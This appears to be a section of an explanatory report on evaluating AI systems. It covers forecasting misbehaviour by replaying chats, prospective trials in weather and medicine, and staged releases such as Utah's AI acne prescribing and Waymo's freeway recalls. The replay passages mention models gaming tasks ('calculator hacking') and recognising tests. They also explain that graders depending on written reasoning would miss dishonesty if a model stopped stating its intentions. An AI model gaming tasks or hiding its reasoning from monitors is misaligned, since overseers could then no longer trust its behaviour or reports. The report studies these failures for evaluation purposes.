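An error like this can have two sources. The simulated environment may differ from the real product, for instance in how its tools respond, or people may be having different conversations by the time the new model is out. The two effects multiply:

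forecast / actual rate = (effect of the simulator) × (effect of using old conversations)

Williams and colleagues measured the error from the simulator by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations in it and comparing the result with GPT-5.4's real rate. They measured the error from using an old model's conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate on those conversations with its simulated rate on its own. The two errors can cancel. If the simulator produces a behaviour half as often as the real product, and the old conversations provoke it twice as often as the new ones, the forecast will be exactly right by accident.

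Most of the large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed that difference. A developer can check for such problems before a release by replaying the current model's conversations with the same model and checking that the rates match.

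Using old conversations hurt the predictions less than one might expect. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed its standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. The researchers had sampled from a long period and now think the most recent conversations would have worked better. These models succeeded one another within a few months in the same product, so the result may not hold for a release that changes what people use the product for.

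### When the model can act

The simulator matters even more for agents, which may call hundreds of tools in one task. A replay without working tools would be unrealistic, but giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm being forecast, as Anthropic and AISI found in their hacking tests.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They replayed about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI staff had carried out with GPT-5.4, to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model then saw a real continuation and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time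 when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This is a check on the simulator rather than a forecast, but it is encouraging because poor simulation caused the worst errors in the chat experiments.

### Tests that look like tests

Models can also recognise ordinary tests, a weakness that replayed conversations mostly avoid. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary tests, which included coding tasks, mathematics questions and tests of honesty. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, which it often mislabelled because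 a user was trying out the model or wanted help with homework.

Models recognised the traditional tests mostly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment in 1.2% of samples from one group of alignment tests and 26.8% from another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These figures don't show whether recognising a test changes what a model does, but a developer who replays real conversations has less reason to worry about that.

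### Forecasts without private data

Only the company that runs a chatbot has its recent conversations. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 by volunteers who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues' forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The forecasts from public data correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing.

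*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested the same idea with five models, and 95% of its forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use, even though the chats date from before any model did this. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks as for the rest. WildChat contains little of that kind of work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

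Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar faults only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for hidden uncertainty. An outside auditor could use public data to learn which ordinary failures are common and which are rare, but the data would be a poor basis for approving a coding agent.

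### Failures that replay will miss

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disaster happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has a 90% chance of missing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but they still want red-teaming and other targeted tests for such harms.

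The audit for new misbehaviour has a similar lower limit on the rates it can detect. It found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, from which the researchers conclude that no new type of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. At that rate the sample would contain about 20 examples, and they assume that the audit never misses a type that appears at least ten times. There is little evidence for this assumption. When they ran the audit retrospectively on simulated conversations for GPT-5.1, it would have caught calculator hacking. This is a useful positive control, but it is the only one, and the behaviour was fairly common in that model.

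Replay also works badly for whatever is new about a model. If a release lets the assistant book appointments or move money, people will make new kinds of requests, and the old conversations will contain few of them. Reweighting the sample can't make up for requests that aren't in it.

The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, after earlier replies by the old model, so the forecast could miss a tendency to mislead people gradually over several replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, though these were estimates of the same tracked categories. The forecast also covers only what the model writes, not how it affects readers.

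Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release can't reveal a fault in the graders, because the same graders produce both numbers. If they catch only half the cases of some behaviour, the forecast and the later count may both be 10 per 100,000 while the true rate is 20. For the dishonesty categories, the graders rely heavily on the model's written reasoning to distinguish lies from mistakes. If a later model stopped writing down its intentions, the graders would flag fewer replies both before and after release, so the forecast would look accurate and the model would seem to have become more honest.

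## What do prospective trials show that tests on stored cases cannot?

OpenAI's replays can't show what a reader would do after the model's reply. Prospective trials use new cases, and some also measure what happens to the people involved.

The simplest design is live forecasting, in which a system predicts future events and testers score the predictions afterwards. In a silent trial, a hospital runs a system on its current patients, but the staff treating them don't see the output. In a randomised trial, people act on the output, and testers randomly assign who gets the system. Each design usually costs more than the one before, and in a randomised trial a bad system can also hurt someone.

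### Hurricanes that haven't formed yet

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) uses live forecasting to test its own forecasters and the main computer models. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Forecast Verification Report*. While a storm is active, the NHC forecasts every six hours where the storm will be, and how strong, at eight times from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, it reconstructs each storm's track and measures how far off the forecasts were. It then compares the average error with that of a simple program that knows only how past storms moved and how this one is moving now:

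skill = 100 × (error of the simple program − error of the forecast) / error of the simple program

In 2025 the NHC's two-day Atlantic track forecasts had a skill of 72%, meaning their errors were just over a quarter of the simple program's. The comparison is needed because storms are easier to predict in some years than in others.

Stored cases can give away answers in ways that are easy to overlook, which can't happen in a prospective trial because the storms don't exist yet. Even the simple program makes substantially smaller errors when testers feed it the tracks as corrected after the storm instead of the estimates forecasters had at the time. The main American physics-based model takes about four hours to run, so its forecast from midday data arrives an hour after the NHC has published its own, but a careless test on stored forecasts would treat it as if it had been available in time.

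Live scoring also makes it harder to pick convenient cases. The NHC applies the same rules to a whole season, so a developer can't leave out a storm that its model forecast badly.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has been tested both on stored cases and prospectively. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts for stored storms from 2023 and 2024 were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Norcross recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* (2026) that hurricane specialists also tried the model on past storms before the 2025 season, and that it did well enough for the National Hurricane Center to consider its forecasts in real time.

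The model remained accurate in live forecasting. In 2025 its Atlantic track forecasts were slightly better than the NHC's official ones from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and in 2026 it did better still. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, the model's track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the NHC's at five days, while its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the NHC's. One referee of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), the *Nature* paper on the model, had independently checked its live forecasts. The referee called live forecasting much harder than standard machine-learning tests, and found that the model still beat existing models on storm strength.

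Another AI model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, did less well in the 2025 season. It predicted storm tracks better than the centre's physics-based model, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that its forecasts of storm strength showed no skill. In August 2026 the developers added a correction that cut the errors in strength to a third when they applied it to the 2025 storms. They already knew how strong those storms had been, so the correction still needs to be tested on new ones.

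A season provides fewer independent cases than forecasts. The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but for only 13 storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. DeepMind's model wasn't yet running for the first two storms. In 2026 the Atlantic had ten named storms and one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so much of that year's evidence comes from the Pacific. Even so, a season is far better evidence than one famous success. In 2025 DeepMind's model gave early warning that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly, but the NHC's science officer said in Freedman's *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (2025) that results over a whole season matter more.

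A trial on live forecasts can still measure the wrong thing. The referee of the *Nature* paper noted that the paper scored only storms that every model had predicted. This keeps the comparison fair, but it favours a cautious model that misses many storms and forecasts the rest well. Average error also doesn't show how much a model's forecasts change from one run to the next. For Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors, but its forecasts swung back and forth between runs. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, thought that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An official deciding whether to evacuate an island may prefer a steady forecast to one that is slightly more accurate on average.

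These scores also don't show how much AI has helped the NHC. In 2025, the first season in which it used AI models, its own Atlantic track errors were below their five-year average at every range, by up to 14%. AI may have contributed, but the storms were probably a little easier to predict, since the simple program's errors at short ranges were up to 8% below average too. The NHC's forecasts had already been improving for decades. Separating these causes would require comparing forecasters who had the AI models with similar forecasters who didn't.

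### Running a system without acting on it

Patients' outcomes change when doctors act on a prediction. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alarm looks false, so an alarm may appear less accurate the more cases it helps prevent. This can't happen in a silent trial, because the staff never see the alarms.

*The silent trial* describes a model for predicting which infants have a kidney swollen by a blockage. On stored cases, its area under the curve, the measure Epic used for its sepsis model, was 0.90. When researchers ran the model silently on new patients, the area fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. They found changes in the infants' ages, the proportion with the problem in the left or right kidney, and the format of the images. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further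 sets of silent data. They needed new data because they had used the first silent set to repair the model.

A silent trial also requires the hospital to connect the system to its own records, which a test on a tidy research file does not. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model installed at a children's hospital to predict how long heart patients would stay. For the first six months of 2024, the model made a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions as the child arrived, and the researchers kept the predictions hidden from clinicians until the actual length of stay was known.

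Calling a study a "silent trial" guarantees little about how it was run. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for such trials and large differences in what researchers call them and how they report them. A regulator would need to ask at least whether the predictions were really hidden and whether anyone changed the model during the trial.

Silent trials also can't show whether staff would notice an alarm, believe it and do something useful. The design hardly works for a chatbot that talks to patients, because what a patient writes next depends on the chatbot's last reply.

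### Why chance should decide who gets the system

If a breast-screening programme lets women choose whether AI helps to read their scans, the AI can appear to prevent cancers just because younger women choose it more often. Suppose the AI makes no difference, and that between screenings one in every 1,000 women under 55 and three in every 1,000 older women develop a cancer. If 80% of the women who choose AI are under 55, their average rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 per 1,000. If only 40% of the others are under 55, their rate is 2.2 per 1,000. The AI then appears to have prevented more than a third of these cancers.

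An analyst who knows the women's ages can correct for differences in age, but not for differences that nobody recorded. If the programme assigns women at random, the two groups will on average be alike in age, family history and everything else. Any difference in outcomes then comes from the AI or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

The comparison group should receive whatever people would get without the system, because almost any system looks good compared with no help at all. Where possible, the people judging outcomes shouldn't know which group each participant was in. Researchers also have to analyse everyone they assigned, including those who dropped out. If patients who find a chatbot confusing drop out and the researchers count only the rest, the chatbot will look better than it is.

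Researchers should name the main outcome, or primary endpoint, before they see any data. If a useless system is judged on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Publicly registering the plan in advance prevents researchers from later presenting that outcome as the main one they had chosen.

Choosing an endpoint often means compromising between the final outcome people care about, such as whether a patient dies, and a surrogate outcome, such as whether a scan reveals a tumour. Researchers can measure a surrogate sooner and expect it to correlate with the final outcome. *AI as an intervention* recommends working backwards from the outcome for patients when designing a medical AI system, and justifying any secondary measures in relation to the main one.

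### Mammograms in Sweden

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening shows how much a trial's result can depend on the endpoint. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and helped them spot possible cancers.

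| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive cancers between screenings | 75 | 89 |

The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't find and that appear before the next round or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more aggressive than those that screening finds. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the criterion.

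That result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer, a cancer news site, presented it as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval also includes no change and a moderate increase. The rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about two times in five.

The evidence that AI helped to find more cancers at screening is stronger, with a p-value of 0.031. But detection is a surrogate outcome. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. The two groups were similar, so they should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet the AI group had about 80 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer in the following period.

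Chance may explain part of this. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers must have been ones that would have stayed hidden for at least two years. Finding some of these early may save lives, but others might never have caused trouble, and the women who had them may have been treated unnecessarily. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to follow the women for much longer and count deaths.

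For a health service that is short of radiologists, "no worse" may be enough. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) said that AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. He also pointed out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that the radiologists had moderate to high experience. A hospital with junior radiologists and a different machine can't assume it would get the same result.

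### When good test scores did not help patients

The radiologists in Sweden were trained to read scans, but the members of the public in the study by Bean and colleagues had to interpret a chatbot's answers on their own. They named a relevant condition in only about a third of cases, while the models alone did so in about 95%.

Compared with participants who used the AI system, the controls had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Most controls used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted. This comparison makes the disappointing result a reason not to deploy the system. Without a control group, a company could have argued that confused patients are hard to help and that some advice is better than none.

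The conversations show part of what went wrong. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. In their final answers, people listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were right. People were only slightly better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

Since trials with people are slow, Bean and colleagues also checked whether a faster test would have predicted the result. They had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than the real participants. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one.

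When simulated patients did well on a scenario, real people were only slightly more likely to choose the right action in it, and no more likely to name the right condition. Newer models may imitate patients better, but a developer who relies on simulated users would have to show this by comparing them with real users.

The researchers added the tests of the models alone after registering their plan. A technical fault also forced them to replace 98 participants and change their rule for when to stop collecting data. Neither seems likely to explain a gap of about 60 percentage points. A bigger limitation is that the participants weren't ill. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to read a long reply.

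### A trial in which the hoped-for result is no difference

Trials can also test whether a model would help people to do harm. Language models outscore experts on some written biology tests, but those tests don't show whether a model would help a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on a series of laboratory tasks relevant to misuse. The researchers had registered the trial in advance, and assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

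The primary endpoint was completing a core set of tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, and the difference was not significant. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant when the researchers counted everyone assigned to the groups. One became significant when they counted only people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

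The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

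A company testing for harm hopes to find no difference, and the smaller its trial, the more likely it is to find none. The Swedish researchers avoided this problem by setting a limit on the increase in interval cancers they would accept and showing that the true increase was probably below it. A regulator could require trials of dangerous abilities to do the same. If the limit had been a 50% increase in completion, this trial would have failed to show that the increase from using the models was below it.

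### When people won't work without AI

Random assignment works only if participants accept what they are assigned, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that software developers did not always do so. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

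METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers now took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. But METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to be missing from the trial. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

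Suppose, for example, that a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer withholds from the trial three in five of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only 14%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the developer chose which tasks to submit before METR assigned them.

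The first trial had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. In the second trial, developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken if they had worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but that would probably put off even more of the enthusiasts. Other kinds of evidence have weaknesses too. In its report on a later survey, METR (2026) describes data from everyday use as plentiful and cheap but distorted by who chooses to use AI. Surveys are also cheap, but people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

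People in a control group may also use AI without permission. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the participants' laptops and the laboratory network, yet four of the 76 controls reported occasionally using AI to help study. Excluding these four didn't change the conclusions. If 30% of a control group used the system and benefited as much as the treatment group, a true improvement of 10 percentage points would appear as 7, and the trial would need about twice as many people to detect it.

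Whether chatbot use by the control group is a flaw depends on what the trial is for. In 2024, Bean and colleagues told their controls to use whatever they would normally use at home. Many people given that instruction today would open a chatbot. A clinic that wants to know whether its own assistant improves on what patients already do should let controls use chatbots. But a regulator who wants to know whether chatbots help at all would need a control group that does not use them.

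### Results about last year's model

The Swedish researchers enrolled their first women in 2021 and published the main result in 2026. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026. The developer from METR's first trial thought it would be a mistake to still cite that trial's result three months later.

Some of a trial's findings, such as patients' habit of leaving out symptoms, still apply after the model is replaced, but the size of an effect applies only to the version tested. This is less of a problem in hurricane forecasting because each season provides a new test at little extra cost, although DeepMind also changes its model from year to year.

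Readers therefore need to know exactly what the researchers tested. CONSORT-AI, an extension of the widely used CONSORT checklist for reporting randomised trials, adds 14 items for medical AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), these items cover the version of the system, where its training data came from, how the researchers handled updates, and how people worked with the system during the trial. A report can satisfy every item and still describe a poor trial, but readers will at least be able to see the trial's flaws.

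CONSORT-AI assumes a medical setting and a system that stays the same. The new guidelines, published in May 2026, apply to trials of any AI system and contain 33 recommendations under five principles. Under these principles, researchers should measure the ability they mean to measure, show that the AI caused the difference, state to whom the result applies, collect enough data, and let others check the work. They should also fix the model version so that the system doesn't change during the trial, and monitor whether people in each group follow their instructions.

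The guidelines also cover effects that spread from one person to another. If a doctor uses an assistant for half of her patients, what she learns from it may change how she treats the other half. Assigning whole clinics at random avoids this, but patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. By the formula for families of similar prompts, 20 clinics with 100 patients each and a within-clinic correlation of 0.05 would provide about as much information as 336 independent patients, not 2,000.

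The guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI has caused an effect. METR's 19% slowdown would not meet that threshold, and neither would the higher detection rate in Sweden, though earlier research had already suggested the Swedish result. The stricter threshold makes false claims of benefit less likely. In a trial that looks for harm, however, it would make a real harm easier to miss, so a regulator should consider whether a false alarm or a missed harm would be worse before applying it there.

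The people in a trial may also differ from later users. In the laboratory trial, 81% of the participants were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences. Bean and colleagues chose a sample resembling the UK adult population, but everyone in it had signed up to an online research platform and spoke English. Random assignment does not remove this difference, because it only makes the groups within a trial similar to each other.

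Rare harms are the hardest for a trial to detect. Even if none of the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group in Sweden had suffered some serious harm, the rule of three would only put its rate below about one in 18,000. Comparing two groups takes more people still. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about:

n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

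If an assistant doubled the rate of a serious harm from one in 10,000 patients to two in 10,000, researchers would need about 235,000 patients in each group of a trial to detect the increase. Few developers will run a trial that large, so they are more likely to discover such a harm by releasing the assistant gradually and monitoring its use.

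## What is learned by releasing a system in stages?

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few users, measures what happens, and then expands, maintains or stops its use. The developer repeats the checks after any change to the system or its use. The robotaxi company Waymo began offering freeway rides this way in November 2025. FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* reports that only some riders could use freeways at first and that Waymo planned to include more riders over time.

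Like a prospective trial, a staged release measures the system on new cases, but it often has no control group. If two in every 100 patients get a rash after an AI system prescribes a cream, the release doesn't show how many would have got one from a dermatologist's prescription. A developer can create a control group by choosing the early users at random and comparing them with people who are still waiting. The early users are also ordinary customers who face any risk while the developer is still measuring it, and some may not realise that they are part of a test.

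The developer should decide in advance what results would make it widen the release or stop it, because afterwards it is easy to explain away each failure as a one-off. Suppose it will widen the release if the first 100 cases contain no serious error. A system that makes serious errors in 5% of cases has only a 0.6% chance of passing, but one that makes them in 1% of cases has a 37% chance. If the developer may try again after each failure, and its fixes don't lower the error rate, the second system has a 75% chance of passing within three attempts. A first stage of this size reliably stops only systems that make serious errors often, so later stages have to catch the rest.

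### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026, the New York start-up Nolla Health began using an AI system to prescribe acne treatments in Utah. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, picks one of eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes people who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system.

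For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescription itself and a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. HealthDay describes a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample.

Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the system agreed with doctors more than 96% of the time in the company's internal tests. At 96%, physicians would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions. Some of these disagreements would be trivial, such as a preference for one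 of two similar gels, so the state needs to define a serious error before it starts counting errors.

Suppose the physicians find no serious errors. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. If Nolla treated 10,000 people at that 0.6% limit, it would make up to 60 serious errors. That may be tolerable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but would not be for heart drugs. If Nolla updated the system after patient 300, only the last 200 cases would count towards the new version, so the limit after 500 patients would be 1.5%.

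These figures assume that physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only a share d of them, the upper limit after n clean cases becomes:

3 / (n × d)

With d at 60%, the limits rise to 5% and 1%. A share that low is plausible, because a reviewer who sees only the photographs and the patient's answers can't notice what they leave out, and may be inclined to approve what the AI has already suggested. Utah could measure d during the first stage, when nothing reaches a pharmacy without approval, by mixing in positive controls, which are invented patients with wrong prescriptions.

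### Does less checking mean less detection?

Checking fewer prescriptions protects fewer patients, but it can still give a good estimate of the error rate. Suppose Nolla treats 1,000 people a month and makes a serious error with one in 500, or about two a month. Physicians who reviewed every prescription and missed nothing would have an 86% chance of finding at least one error in a given month. If they reviewed a random 10% sample, the chance would be 18%. Over a year, though, the sample would cover 1,200 prescriptions. If none contained a serious error, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.25%, which is lower than the limit after the first 500 patients.

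The sample does much less to protect individual patients. Of the roughly 24 people who received a bad prescription that year, about 22 would have one that no physician reviewed. Even in the second stage, when physicians review every prescription, a patient may already be using the cream by the time someone spots the mistake.

How often physicians check matters most when the error rate suddenly rises. If an update raised it to 2%, about 20 patients a month would get a bad prescription. Physicians who checked 25 prescriptions a week would have a 40% chance of finding an error in the first week and a 64% chance by the end of the second. If they instead checked 100 at the end of the month, they would have an 87% chance, but by then all of those patients would have their prescriptions. The weekly version of Utah's plan would be safer than the monthly one, even with the same total number of checks.

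The pilot has other checks besides samples. The AI refers cases to physicians when its confidence is low, although this can't catch mistakes it makes with high confidence. Patients have weekly check-ins, and Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. It must also report how often the AI and the physicians agree. A patient will probably mention a painful rash, but can't report that the AI mistook another skin disease for acne, because the patient doesn't know it happened.

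Reaching a certain number of patients is also a poor reason on its own to reduce the checks. HealthDay reports that two other companies with new Utah pilots, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. This requirement lets someone outside the company examine the results first.

### A good average and a bad condition

Waymo has released its cars city by city for much longer and has a far larger record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

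*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was 68% for crashes of any kind that a person would typically report to the police. Austin was the exception, with a rate 4% above that of human drivers, but Waymo had driven relatively little there. Waymo still hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths, which fits Kalra and Paddock's calculation that this would take 275 million miles even with no deaths.

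Waymo's freeway driving went less well. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the federal road-safety agency, lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made some changes and resumed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway rides on 25 June.

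On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

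The ban is consistent with the 82% reduction. An average mostly reflects common conditions, so performance in a rare condition can be terrible without changing the average much. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction zone and that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles everywhere. Suppose also that driverless cars have 0.67 on ordinary roads but 37.7 in construction zones, ten times the human rate. The driverless average would then be 0.9999 × 0.67 + 0.0001 × 37.7, or about 0.674, and the overall reduction would still round to 82%.

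Waymo's real figures are even less informative about freeway construction. The company compares crash rates only on surface streets, because it has driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. It also counts only crashes, so the figures leave out a car that speeds past road workers without hitting anyone. A regulator has to weigh such near misses separately, because the danger would show up in the crash rate only after someone was hurt.

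Counting the cars involved can also overstate the evidence. All of Waymo's affected cars share the same driving software, so seven cars that enter one closure on the same day are closer to one independent observation than to seven.

### A repair needs its own evidence

Waymo's freeway rides resumed after a restriction and repairs, but the problems in construction zones came back. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action.

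More than four months had passed since freeway rides resumed. Even if those months had been free of incidents, they would have been only modest evidence that the repair worked. If an unrepaired fleet had an incident every two months on average, it would have a 14% chance of going four months without one. By the rule of three, Waymo would need six months without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. It would need longer if it drove fewer freeway miles than before, or if road crews closed fewer lanes.

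Something similar seems to have happened with school buses. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped buses whose red lights were flashing. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the software update failed, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

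On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, its entire driverless fleet. Waymo had finished the update for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recalls.

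### Narrowing the permission

California was able to restrict Waymo without banning it entirely. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, explains that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's existing permit and left the rest in place. The cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, where the evidence for them is strong. Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. The restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault.

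A restriction on a system's use shouldn't depend on the ability that is in doubt. Waymo's filing attributes the incidents partly to cars failing to recognise construction zones, so the cars could not reliably have obeyed a ban on entering those zones, even though it might seem more precise than a ban on freeways. Freeways are on the map, so Waymo can keep its cars off them whether or not the software recognises construction zones.

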